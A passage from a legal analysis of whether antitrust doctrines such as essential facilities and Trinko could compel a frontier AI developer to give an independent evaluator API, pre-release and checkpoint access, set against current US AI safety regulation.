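Guggenberger observes that courts have applied the essential facilities doctrine mainly to physical infrastructure, although its potential now lies with online platforms. In *Essential Data* (2014), Abrahamson argues that the doctrine should sometimes open a dominant company's data to competitors. The Ninth Circuit rejected AliveCor's claim to Apple's heart-rate data because AliveCor could compete without the old readings, not because data are intangible. It therefore did not rule out a stronger claim of this kind.

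D's API fits the three conditions fairly well. Many customers can share it, and businesses use it for many purposes, including writing software and answering customers. Checkpoints from the middle of a training run fit less well, because few people outside D would use them for anything except research.

The theory is most helpful to E because E's reports are public goods. Once E publishes a report, everyone can use it, including people who never buy anything from D, and E cannot charge most of them. An evaluation might be worth millions to the public even if E can afford to pay only $20,000 for it. Frischmann and Waller argue that an owner who allocates access by willingness to pay will shut out too many users like E, because neither the owner nor the user collects most of the benefit. They would therefore apply the essential facilities doctrine more readily to infrastructure that supports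 public goods as well as commercial products, and keep it very narrow for purely commercial infrastructure.

This is probably the best economic argument for giving evaluators access. It would still not win E's case, because Frischmann and Waller keep the *MCI* test and apply the doctrine only where the owner competes with the company it excludes and uses its control to stay dominant. Where the owner does not compete with those it excludes, Frischmann and Waller point to common carrier law, which requires businesses such as railways to serve the public. *Aspen Skiing*, E's best precedent for the closed account, also fits their theory badly. They consider it the hardest of the leading cases to justify as a case about infrastructure.

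Open access would not give E everything it wants either. Frischmann and Waller use the term to mean access on the same terms for all users, whatever they plan to do with it. The owner can still charge, and the authorities can still restrict dangerous uses, as they do with hazardous cargo on highways. Access on those terms would suit E's API account. But pre-release access with the safeguards off is reserved for a few vetted testers, and an evaluator worried about dangerous models is unlikely to want D to extend it to everyone.

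### Who pays for the next model

Critics of forced sharing reply that somebody must pay to build a facility before it can be cheap to share. Frischmann accepts that there is a conflict. Once a non-rival good exists, society generally gains from letting as many people as possible use it, but a producer that cannot charge enough to recover its costs may never create the next one.

On the earlier figures, D charges $10 per million tokens and spends $4 on running the model, which leaves $6 to pay for training. If training cost $3 billion, D must sell 500 trillion tokens, or five months' output, to get its money back. If a court gives the weights to another developer, that developer has no training costs to recover and can charge little more than $4. D then has to cut its price or lose customers, and it may never recover the $3 billion.

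The worry about investment that the Supreme Court raised in *Trinko* would be a serious objection to a competing developer's claim. The U.S. Department of Justice expressed the same worry in a report it later withdrew, and so does the antitrust lawyer John Taladay in CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Essential Digital Facilities* (2023). Stephen Maurer argues in the same issue that digital products can depend on sharing as much as on competition, and that judges should give the benefits of sharing equal weight.

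The comparison with public infrastructure also favours D. Governments have built, subsidised or regulated most roads, ports and power grids. Frischmann and Waller suggest that heavy public subsidies may explain the few decisions that treated sports stadiums as essential facilities. Private investors pay for most frontier models and have no regulator to guarantee their return, so they may reasonably demand more control than the owner of a subsidised bridge.

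E's API account hardly affects that return. At the full price, E's $20,000 covers $8,000 in running costs and contributes $12,000 towards training. A critical report could cost D far more in lost sales, but if the report is accurate, D loses those sales because buyers have learned something true about its product. Antitrust courts have little reason to protect profits that depend on buyers not knowing such facts. If E used the account to train a competing model, D's objection would be as strong as it is against a competitor.

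Non-rivalry also doesn't help E show that others cannot duplicate D's model. D can copy its own weights for almost nothing, but a competitor must train its own substitute, and several have done so. Vipra and Korinek expected high training costs to push the market for the most capable models towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Even then, they found that models behind the frontier faced strong competition.

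### Which access D could feasibly give

E has a strong case that D could feasibly restore the closed account. D served E until the critical report appeared, still sells the same service to the public, and would need no new equipment to resume. E's tests would use a trivial share of D's computing power. D can address the risk of distillation by verifying E's identity, limiting the volume of its tests and banning the use of outputs for training. That risk would therefore justify a refusal only if E had broken or rejected such rules.

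Pre-release testing is probably feasible too, because D has let E do it before. D would have to explain what had changed. The new model might have more dangerous capabilities and need stronger security, or D might have set aside too few chips to run it for outsiders before launch. Either explanation could justify moving the tests on site or reducing their number, but would be a less convincing reason to exclude E completely if other evaluators were still testing the same model.

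Whether D can feasibly provide access to the checkpoints depends on what E asks it to do. A court is unlikely to find it feasible for D to hand over copies, because a leak would be irreversible and E could do much of its research without them. Running the checkpoints on D's premises is a closer question. OpenAI's agreements are evidence that a large developer can arrange this, but OpenAI chose its assessors and agreed to spend its researchers' time on them. If D has no such programme, it would have to create a secure workspace and take engineers away from other projects, and it could fairly argue that the doctrine does not require this. That argument is much weaker if D already hosts other evaluators and has room for another.

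## What Trinko says about regulatory oversight

E could satisfy all four parts of the *MCI* test and still lose its essential facilities claim if a regulator can already make the owner share. In *Trinko* the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that the doctrine serves no purpose where such a regulator exists, and some lawyers now treat the absence of one as a fifth element. The Court also gave regulation as a reason not to create new duties under section 2. The two statements apply to different claims and depend on different facts about the regulator.

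### Verizon's unfilled orders

Until 1996 the company that became Verizon had an exclusive franchise for local telephone service in its part of New York. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 sought to end such monopolies by requiring the companies that held them to help new competitors. A competitor could buy Verizon's service at wholesale and resell it, connect its own equipment to Verizon's network, or lease individual parts of the network at a price based on cost. If the two sides could not agree on terms, either could demand arbitration. AT&T and Verizon went to arbitration, and New York's Public Service Commission approved their agreement in 1997.

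The Act also gave Verizon a reason to cooperate. Local telephone companies had long been shut out of the long-distance market. Verizon could enter that market by meeting a 14-item checklist, which included giving competitors nondiscriminatory access to its network. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved Verizon's application for New York in December 1999.

Competitors placed their orders through an electronic link to Verizon's ordering system and could not serve their customers without it. In late 1999 they complained that many orders were going unfilled, and the FCC and the New York commission both investigated. In March 2000 Verizon agreed in a consent decree with the FCC to pay $3 million to the US Treasury. Under the New York commission's orders, it also owed its competitors $10 million. Verizon had to send performance reports weekly to the FCC and daily to the commission,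 and it faced further penalties if it failed again. By the end of July the FCC had ended the decree and the commission had lifted the extra reporting requirements.

The Trinko law firm sued the day after the FCC settlement, on behalf of itself and other AT&T customers, who had received none of this money. The only specific failure its complaint alleged was the one the regulators had just penalised. The trial court dismissed the case, an appeals court revived the antitrust claim, and the Supreme Court rejected it in January 2004, nearly four years after the firm sued. The regulators had dealt with the problem in well under a year.

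### Two statements about regulation

Justice Scalia discussed essential facilities at the end of Part III of his opinion, after explaining why the case differed from *Aspen Skiing*. He wrote that the doctrine applies only where access is unavailable, and that "where access exists, the doctrine serves no purpose". He then quoted a treatise by Phillip Areeda and Herbert Hovenkamp, who recommend that courts deny these claims where an agency has "effective power to compel sharing and to regulate its scope and terms". The law firm had argued that the 1996 Act's sharing duties supported its claim, but Scalia thought those duties made the claim unnecessary.

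The complaint was that Verizon's competitors did not have satisfactory access, and they did not. But they had a legal right to it that two agencies could enforce, which Scalia considered enough to defeat the claim. A plaintiff can therefore lose under this passage even if the facility's owner is still denying it access when it sues.

After finding that the claim fitted no existing exception to the right to refuse to deal, the Court considered in Part IV whether to create one. It gave particular weight to whether there was a "regulatory structure designed to deter and remedy anticompetitive harm". Where one exists, the Court reasoned, an antitrust suit adds little benefit, and it weighed that benefit against the risk of mistaken verdicts and endless technical disputes. Its main example of such a structure at work was the regulators' handling of the unfilled orders. The FCC could also have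 suspended or revoked Verizon's permission to sell long-distance service.

| | Part III | Part IV |
|---|---|---|
| Which claim does it affect? | Essential facilities | A new kind of refusal-to-deal claim |
| What does the court ask? | Can an agency compel sharing and regulate its terms? | Does regulation deter and remedy harm to competition? |
| What if the answer is yes? | The claim fails | The argument for a new duty is much weaker |
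| What if the answer is no? | The plaintiff must still prove the rest of its claim | The court still weighs the costs of a new duty |

Parts III and IV can give different answers for the same agency. Suppose Congress created an AI safety agency that could order D to admit evaluators and could set the conditions of their work. Its purpose would be public safety, so D could not easily describe it as a remedy for harm to competition under Part IV. But E could get access through the agency, so its essential facilities claim would probably fail under Part III. If the agency could instead fine D for excluding competitors but could not make it admit anyone, D would have a good argument under Part IV and none under Part III.

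Neither passage directly blocks a claim that already fits *Aspen Skiing*. E's claim over the closed account comes closest to that case and could in principle proceed even if a regulator oversaw D. E's claim to the checkpoints fits no existing exception, so E would have to address Part III if it relied on the essential facilities doctrine and Part IV if it asked for a new duty.

### Four elements or five

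The Supreme Court did not add a fifth element to the *MCI* test. It left open whether the essential facilities doctrine exists and explained only why the law firm would lose if it did. Even the phrase about "effective power" is quoted from the treatise, and Scalia introduced it with "it is said".

Lower courts have still treated the passage as binding, but they disagree about where it fits in the essential facilities test. In *Metronet Services Corporation v. Qwest Corporation* (2004), the Ninth Circuit kept the four elements and considered regulatory oversight under the first, because a facility is essential only if it is "otherwise unavailable". *Deconstructing Trinko* (Cavanagh, 2024) also lists four elements, but some summaries add a fifth, the absence of an agency with power to compel access.

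The numbering could affect the burden of proof. A plaintiff must prove the elements of its claim, so on the Ninth Circuit's approach E would have to show that no agency could order D to admit it. If a court treated regulatory oversight as a defence, D would have to identify the agency and show what it could do. Because the relevant powers are mostly set out in public statutes, the burden would seldom decide a case, but it could matter where the parties disagreed about how well an agency used its powers.

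Under either approach, the condition helps only the defendant. If an agency has effective power to compel access, the claim fails, however essential the facility is. If there is no such agency, E must still prove that D is a monopolist, that E needs access to compete, and everything else the doctrine requires. Most American businesses are not subject to any agency that could make them share their property with a competitor, and nearly all of those businesses may lawfully refuse to share it.

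Cavanagh thinks *Trinko* reveals little about how antitrust law should apply to less regulated businesses, including digital markets. That is a fair reading of the passages on regulation, but the Court's general reasons for caution, such as the effect of forced sharing on investment, do not depend on there being a regulator. Courts relied on *Trinko* in ruling against Novell and AliveCor, although neither Microsoft nor Apple had a regulator like the FCC overseeing the disputed access.

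### What makes an agency's power effective

*MetroNet* was one of the first cases to test the new rule. Qwest, the main local telephone company in Washington State, gave a volume discount to businesses with more than 20 lines. MetroNet combined the lines of many small businesses, bought service at the discounted price and resold it to them. Qwest estimated that MetroNet and other resellers were costing it more than $300,000 a month. In 1997 it began requiring more than 20 lines at each location, which ended the discount for MetroNet's customers.

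The Ninth Circuit first ruled that MetroNet's antitrust claims against Qwest could go to trial. The Supreme Court told it to reconsider after *Trinko*, and the Ninth Circuit then ruled for Qwest. The essential facilities claim failed because Washington's utilities commission could compel Qwest to share its network under the 1996 Act. MetroNet objected that this kind of sharing was useless to its resale business. The court answered that the doctrine protects reasonable access to the facility, even if the plaintiff's existing business model does not survive.

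MetroNet also offered expert testimony that the commission had too little authority and too few resources to control Qwest's prices. The Ninth Circuit replied that an agency unable to regulate prices might still be able to compel sharing. This is hard to reconcile with the treatise, which also calls for power over the terms of sharing. A right to use a facility at whatever price the owner chooses may be worth very little. MetroNet was in a weak position to make this argument, though, because it already had an agreement to connect with Qwest's network, and other companies had successfully taken their disputes to the commission.

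The Eleventh Circuit's *Covad Communications Company v. BellSouth Corporation* (2004) made essential facilities claims even easier to defeat. Covad sold fast internet service over BellSouth's telephone lines and accused BellSouth of obstructing its access. The court wrote that an essential facilities claim should fail where an agency "is authorized to compel access". It did not ask how well the agencies used that authority. If a court followed this wording strictly, E could lose because an agency had a power to compel access, even if the agency had never used it.

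In the *Brief for the States of New York et al. as Amici Curiae*, New York and fourteen other jurisdictions had warned the Supreme Court that regulators can have formal power without getting results. They wrote that regulators in the 1970s were fairly good at overcoming AT&T's outright refusals to connect competitors, but not its many smaller obstructions, and that it took antitrust suits, including MCI's, to open the long-distance market. The states also pointed out that Verizon had asked the FCC not to impose stricter safeguards in New York, arguing that competitors could always sue it for treble damages under antitrust law. The FCC mentioned the same risk of liability when it approved Verizon's application.

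The states argued that antitrust suits should remain available because competitors faced "death by a thousand cuts". Scalia quoted the phrase but drew the opposite conclusion, because a judge with no special knowledge of telephone networks could hardly sort through a thousand small disputes.

Spulber and Yoo (2007), in *Mandating Access to Telecom and the Internet*, found courts and scholars divided over the result. Some thought that a regulatory regime left antitrust courts with no role, while others wanted to look closely at what the particular regime did. The second approach seems to fit the word "effective" better. Suppose an agency could order D to reopen E's account but took two years to decide a complaint. D would probably have replaced the model by then, so the order would be almost useless to E. Under the Eleventh Circuit's wording, E's claim might still fail.

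An agency's oversight can also count against a plaintiff when the agency considers a complaint and takes no action. In applying Part IV, the Ninth Circuit noted that Washington's commission had investigated Qwest's pricing in 1992 and later ordered it to drop an earlier version of the same scheme. In 1997 the commission heard MetroNet's objections and let the new prices take effect. The court took this history as evidence of an attentive regulator and declined to expand section 2. It also noted that MetroNet had apparently never filed a formal complaint. If any agency had power over D, E would be wise to complain to it before going to court.

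### When the owner offers bad terms

One of Covad's claims survived in the Eleventh Circuit. Covad alleged a price squeeze, in which a company charges competitors so much for an input, and its own retail customers so little, that the competitors cannot make a profit. The court held that this claim rested on traditional antitrust rules about predatory pricing, so *Trinko* did not bar it.

The Supreme Court largely closed this route in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009). Independent internet providers that bought access to AT&T's lines and competed with it for retail customers alleged a price squeeze. FCC requirements obliged AT&T to supply them, but it had no antitrust duty to do so. The Court held that a company with no antitrust duty to sell at wholesale need not offer wholesale terms that its competitors like. The providers could still win if AT&T's retail prices were themselves predatory,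 but that is much harder to prove.

If D reopened E's account at ten times the public price, E would first have to show that antitrust law required D to supply it at all. Showing that the price was ruinous would not be enough. Shulman writes in *Refusals to Deal* that *Trinko* and *linkLine* together cast serious doubt on the older limits on monopolists. Nachbar notes, however, that the Court acknowledged in *linkLine* that a duty to deal can exist, though only while rejecting a different claim.

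### Regulators with only part of the power

An agency may be able to order one kind of access and not another. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), a company sold electricity to towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When some of the towns decided to run their own systems, the company refused to sell them power at wholesale or to "wheel" power for them, which means carrying electricity they had bought from someone else.

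The Federal Power Commission could order a utility to connect its lines to a town's system and sell it power, if the commission found this to be in the public interest. It could not order wheeling, which means carrying other suppliers' power over the utility's lines. Congress had considered requiring utilities to carry power for anyone who reasonably asked, but dropped the idea before passing the Federal Power Act in 1935. The Supreme Court upheld the antitrust judgment against both the refusal to sell power and the refusal to wheel it. It found no sign that Congress had meant the commission's limited authority over connections to replace antitrust law.

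Under Part III of *Trinko*, the towns' need for wheeling would still support an essential facilities claim on the facts of *Otter Tail*, because no agency could order it. Their need for a connection and wholesale power would be more doubtful support, because the commission had authority to order both and had used it for the village of Elbow Lake, Minnesota. Scalia did not discuss these powers in *Trinko* and distinguished *Otter Tail* on another ground, so *Otter Tail* remains good law. In 1978 Congress gave the commission's successor some power to order wheeling, and in 1992 it expanded that power, which would make the essential facilities argument harder for a town today.

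A court should therefore consider each of E's requests separately. An agency's power to make D reopen a customer's account would be irrelevant to E's request for the checkpoints unless the agency could also order access to them. An agency that could inspect the checkpoints itself but could not let E see them would not have power to compel sharing with E.

*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) arose after the exchange told its members in 1959 to disconnect their private telephone wires to Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer who relied on the wires but did not belong to the exchange. The exchange gave Silver no notice and refused to explain its decision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had authority to review the exchange's rules, but not how the exchange applied them in individual cases such as Silver's. The Supreme Court found "nothing built into the regulatory scheme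 which performs the antitrust function" and held the exchange liable.

Scalia quoted that line in Part IV of *Trinko* to describe the opposite of Verizon's situation. Where nothing in the regulatory scheme performs the function of antitrust, he wrote, antitrust is worth "its sometimes considerable disadvantages". E would be in a similar position to Silver if an agency reviewed D's written safety policies but had no say over whom D cut off. Like Silver, E could lose its connection for a bad reason, and no official could ask what the reason was. But the exchange's members acted together, so *Silver* does not establish that a company acting alone has a duty to deal. It does help E answer D's argument that regulation makes a lawsuit unnecessary.

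### Implied immunity

D might go further and argue that regulation had displaced antitrust law altogether. This defence, called implied immunity, applies when Congress has not expressly exempted an industry but applying antitrust law would conflict with the way a regulator oversees it. Implied immunity can defeat any antitrust claim about the conduct it covers, including one based on an agreement between competitors, whereas Part III of *Trinko* defeats only an essential facilities claim.

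Courts do not lightly infer immunity from antitrust law. In *Silver* (1963), the Supreme Court said it would infer immunity only as far as necessary to make the regulatory statute work. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), it gave the exchange immunity for fixing its members' commission rates. The SEC had direct authority over those rates and had been reviewing them for years.

The leading modern case is *Credit Suisse Securities v. Billing* (2007). Investors accused ten investment banks of conspiring to make buyers of popular new shares pay extra, for example by promising to buy more shares later at higher prices. The Supreme Court held that securities law barred the antitrust suit because the practices were central to what securities law regulates, and the SEC had authority over them and used it. There was also a serious risk that antitrust suits would conflict with securities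 law. The SEC permits some conversations between banks and investors and forbids others that look very similar, and different juries might draw the line in different places. Banks could then avoid lawful conversations for fear of treble damages.

Scalia thought the 1996 Act was in some respects a good candidate for implied immunity, but Congress had ruled that out with a saving clause that preserved the antitrust laws in full. The clause also hurt the law firm's case, because it meant the Act could not expand antitrust law. Breaking the Act's sharing rules was therefore not in itself an antitrust violation.

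The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States and the Federal Trade Commission* took a similar position. It supported Verizon but rejected the idea that detailed regulation alone creates immunity. It argued that regulation can change the economic analysis, for example by making a profitable business unprofitable, and that the effect depends on the industry and the facts. A later plaintiff, Covad, lost part of its case in the D.C. Circuit and complained that the judges had created an exception to section 2 for one industry. In a 2005 order in *Covad Communications Company v. Bell Atlantic Corporation*, the judges called this "baseless" and said they had applied the ordinary rules.

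A saving clause in an AI statute would therefore protect E from a claim of implied immunity, but would not stop D from relying on *Trinko*. The 1996 Act had such a clause, and the law firm lost anyway. Without a saving clause, D would have to show a real conflict with antitrust law to claim immunity, such as an agency rule forbidding D to give outsiders the access E wanted. A rule that only required D to test its own models would be a poor basis for immunity, because D could obey it and still let E run tests.

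### Whether plaintiffs lose either way

Critics can fairly object that these rules leave a plaintiff no way to win. The claim fails under Part III if a regulator can order access. Otherwise, the court must set and enforce the terms itself, and Scalia wrote in Part IV that courts are badly suited to that work. He also quoted Areeda's view that no court should impose a duty to deal that it cannot adequately supervise.

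The first half of the dilemma is less harsh than it sounds, because a plaintiff who loses on the ground that an agency can order access may still get access by asking the agency. Verizon's competitors were in roughly this position. They received $10 million and a working order system without winning an antitrust case. This possibility helps a plaintiff little if the agency is slow or unwilling, so it matters a great deal how a court reads "effective."

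The Ninth Circuit offered an answer to the second half in *MetroNet*. If the defendant already sells the product to the public, a court can order it to sell to the plaintiff on the same terms, without inventing a price or managing the relationship from day to day. This did not help MetroNet, because Qwest already sold to it on those terms and MetroNet wanted better ones. The answer fits E's closed account well, because D has a public price and standard conditions and E asks only for those.

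*Otter Tail* also suggests that an agency may be able to supervise a relationship it has no power to begin. The trial court ordered the company to deal with the towns, but left disputes about the terms of connection to the Federal Power Commission. Where an agency can do this, Part III need not defeat the claim, and the court need not act as the regulator.

For the checkpoints, the objection is largely correct. D has no price for them and no customers whose terms a court could copy. If an agency could order D to show them to E, E would have to go to that agency. If no agency could, a judge would have to decide which checkpoints E could see, where and for how long. Pre-release testing is an intermediate case. A court could borrow the terms D gives other evaluators, but D may have negotiated those one at a time, and they are a less certain guide than a published price.

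## Whether current US oversight of AI would block a claim

No US agency can currently order D to let E test its models or see its checkpoints, so regulation probably would not defeat E's essential facilities claim. D's position will improve in 2028, when Illinois begins requiring large developers to give an independent auditor access to their records. But D will choose the auditor, and E may still have no access.

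Under Part III of *Trinko*, an essential facilities claim fails if an agency has effective power to compel sharing and regulate its terms. Under Part IV, courts are less willing to create a new duty to deal if regulation already deters and remedies harm to competition. The table applies both tests to the main US regimes and to the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that has not become law.

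| Regime | Can an agency compel access? | For whom? | Can it set the scope and terms? | Is it meant to protect competition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | An auditor the developer hires | No | No |
| Federal testing before release | No | Government testers | Only by agreement | No |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No | Nobody | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Partly, by suing for penalties | An auditor the developer hires | No, the statute and the developer do | No |
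| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Yes | A licensed verifier the developer hires | Yes, by regulation | Hardly |

### Federal pledges and voluntary testing

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The accord calls for four layers of control (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of all this. The text says these measures may eventually belong in legislation, but it created no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally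 binding' safety commitments* (Duball), the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the six companies then accepted:

| What each company promised | By when |
|---|---|
| Bring in an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
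| Publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | End of January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the Accord "nonbinding", and the new dates do not make it binding. If D signed the Accord and then hired no auditor, no official could fine it or order it to admit one.

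The companies agreed the dates with the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump set up in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is one of its three vice chairs. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) described both men as its heads. Because Ferguson's commission enforces antitrust law, D could argue that a competition regulator already oversees the industry.

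This argument is weak because the task force has no regulatory powers of its own. It coordinates federal policy and answers to the president and the White House chief of staff (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). The task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers.

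The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, as Stan (2026) notes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its leaders did warn AI companies, as a regulator might, that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" after safety incidents. One vice chair is also building a system for companies to report such incidents, but the reports would go to the government and not to E.

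Ferguson's own agency, the Federal Trade Commission, could sue D for monopolization and seek an order requiring D to share. But that would be antitrust enforcement, not the industry regulation the Supreme Court had in mind in *Trinko*. If the Commission's general authority were enough to satisfy Part III, almost no essential facilities claim could succeed in any industry.

Federal testing agreements are no more useful to D. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a government testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before release. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a broader arrangement. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), developers can give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of hacking. Taking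 part is voluntary, and the government cannot approve or block a release. Even if these arrangements were compulsory, they would give government testers, not E, access to D's models.

D might reply that the White House has considerable influence without a statute, as its September request about the UK AI Security Institute suggests. But the treatise quoted in *Trinko* refers to power to compel sharing, and the September request was for less sharing. E also has no procedure for asking the White House to press D, whereas Verizon's competitors could demand arbitration and complain to two agencies.

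### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess those risks. Neither law requires the developer to hire an auditor or give an outsider any particular access.

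The duty to follow the framework could give the state some power over outside testing. Suppose D promises in its framework that at least one outside evaluator will test every major model before release. If D then released a model without such a test, the state could sue it for breaking its own rules. But D can rewrite the promise as long as it publishes and explains the change. A power to enforce only D's current promises is a poor match for the treatise's "effective power", and a promise to use outside evaluators would not oblige D to use E.

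Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The state's House had passed the bill by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. The duty to publish a framework starts on the same date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), although other parts of the law start a year earlier.

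Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois's audit requirement has no equivalent in California or New York. The developer chooses the auditor, who must have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. Wilson Sonsini points out that these include unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to work on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The audit report must say whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any significant departures and assess the developer's internal controls.

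This would not give an auditor everything E wants:

- **The API account.** The law does not require D to sell to anyone.
- **Pre-release testing.** An auditor could ask for the records of D's own tests, but D has no clear duty to let the auditor run new ones.
- **The checkpoints.** An auditor could see them only if they were reasonably necessary for judging compliance. "Materials" is also a more natural word for documents than for a model on which someone wants to run experiments.

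An auditor would probably have the best claim to D's monitoring records, because it could hardly assess internal controls without them.

State officials have less control over this access than telephone regulators had over Verizon's network. Under SB 315, no official approves the auditor or the terms of its work. The state emergency management agency and the attorney general receive a redacted copy of the report, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version.

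Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. With the $1 billion in monthly sales assumed earlier, D would take in $3 million in a little over two hours. D would have other reasons to comply, such as its reputation with customers, but a court that took the word "effective" seriously would have to ask whether a penalty this size could make D share anything it badly wanted to keep private.

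E could not enforce SB 315, because it creates no private right to sue. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York's law contains the same express bar and that California's does not. That difference is of little use to E, because the California law gives evaluators no right of access.

D could argue that the three laws should count together. Davis Wright Tremaine describes them as a de facto national compliance standard, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this route to national rules, which the company calls "reverse federalism". State regulation can count under *Trinko*, where one of the two regulators was a state commission. But the requirements the three laws share mostly concern disclosure, and only one state requires an audit, starting in 2028.

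That date could still matter to a lawsuit E files now. *Trinko* took nearly four years from the first complaint to the Supreme Court's decision. An injunction governs future conduct, so a judge considering one in 2029 would look at the law as it stood then.

### An evaluator the developer did not choose

Suppose D hires an auditor, A, by the Accord's deadline and still refuses to deal with E. D could quote *Trinko*'s statement that "where access exists, the doctrine serves no purpose" and argue that A has access and is as independent as E.

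This argument is weak because the Court was discussing access for the companies that wanted it. Each of Verizon's competitors, including AT&T, had its own right to use the network, and Verizon could not have satisfied the law by supplying only one competitor of its choice. A's contract with D gives E no rights. It also gives A no lasting right, since D can presumably let the contract expire and hire someone else the next year.

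The Eleventh Circuit's wording in *Covad* is more favourable to D, because it requires only that an agency "is authorized to compel access". D could argue that the Illinois attorney general is authorised to enforce the auditor's access, even if that rarely happens. But the 1996 Act entitled Covad itself to use BellSouth's lines, so dismissing E's claim because an official could help A would extend the case considerably.

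D could also cite the Ninth Circuit's decision in *MetroNet* that the doctrine does not protect a plaintiff's preferred business model, and argue that E should compete to become D's auditor instead of asking for independent access. But MetroNet could use its rights to Qwest's network without Qwest's consent. E would need D's consent to become its auditor, just as it already does for independent access.

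D's best argument, which has little to do with regulation, is that an audit under either the Accord or SB 315 is a service D buys. If A wins the contract and E does not, D has declined to buy from E, as companies routinely do when they choose between suppliers. A court would be very reluctant to treat a losing bidder as a company denied an essential facility, even if D preferred A because it expected a less critical report.

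This is a good defense to E's claim if E asked to be D's official auditor, and a fairly good one if E asked for the kind of access to internal records that D gave A for the audit. It is no defense to D's closing E's account. E was a customer paying the public price, and D's decision to hire A for a different job does not explain why D stopped selling to E.

A's presence would also make it harder for D to argue that it cannot feasibly accommodate outsiders, because D would already have security rules, a place to work and staff who answer an auditor's questions. Latham & Watkins advises developers to start building these arrangements well before 2028, and says that some can adapt the procedures they already use for outside access to model weights. If D gave A checkpoints but refused them to E on the same terms, E could also point to discrimination.

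On the other hand, D could point to A as evidence that evaluators still compete. If A and three others still have access, excluding E may do little harm to competition in evaluation services. Latham & Watkins expects the pool of qualified auditors to be small at first, because financial auditors often lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers often lack experience of formal audits. A small pool makes the loss of any one evaluator more serious, but that alone does not make E's loss a harm to competition.

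### Safety rules and the antitrust function

None of the current regimes is much like the "regulatory structure" described in Part IV of *Trinko*. The three state laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An Illinois auditor must check whether D manages these risks as the law requires, but need not check whether D has excluded a competitor.

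Suppose D sells a monitoring tool and closes E's account to weaken E's competing tool. D could still publish an excellent safety framework, report every incident on time and pass its annual audit, so the Illinois attorney general would have nothing to enforce under SB 315. E would be in much the same position as the dealer in *Silver*.

Part IV would therefore give D little help if E asked a court to recognise a new duty to deal. But E would still face the Supreme Court's other reasons for caution, including the effect on investment and the difficulty of setting terms. Setting terms for access to the checkpoints is even harder without a regulator, because no agency could supervise the access that the court ordered.

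Safety law could also strengthen D's business reasons for refusing. The Illinois framework must explain how D protects unreleased model weights from theft. D could argue that giving E copies would conflict with those protections, and a court would probably take that argument seriously. But the same rules allow D to control an auditor's access through on-site work and confidentiality agreements, so they support limiting E's access to the checkpoints more than refusing it entirely.

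D is unlikely to win full immunity from antitrust law. The Accord and the June executive order are not statutes and cannot repeal the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court held in *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980) that a state can shield private conduct from federal antitrust law, under the state-action doctrine, only if it has clearly expressed a policy of restraining competition and actively supervises the conduct. SB 315 lets D choose an auditor, but it expresses no policy of keeping other evaluators out, and no state official reviews whom D turns away.

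### What a mandatory access law would change

Congress has passed no law requiring outside access to frontier models. Duball writes that Congress is at an impasse and that Trump still opposes federal legislation. A Senate bill on mandatory reviews failed to advance on 29 September, the day the companies signed the Accord.

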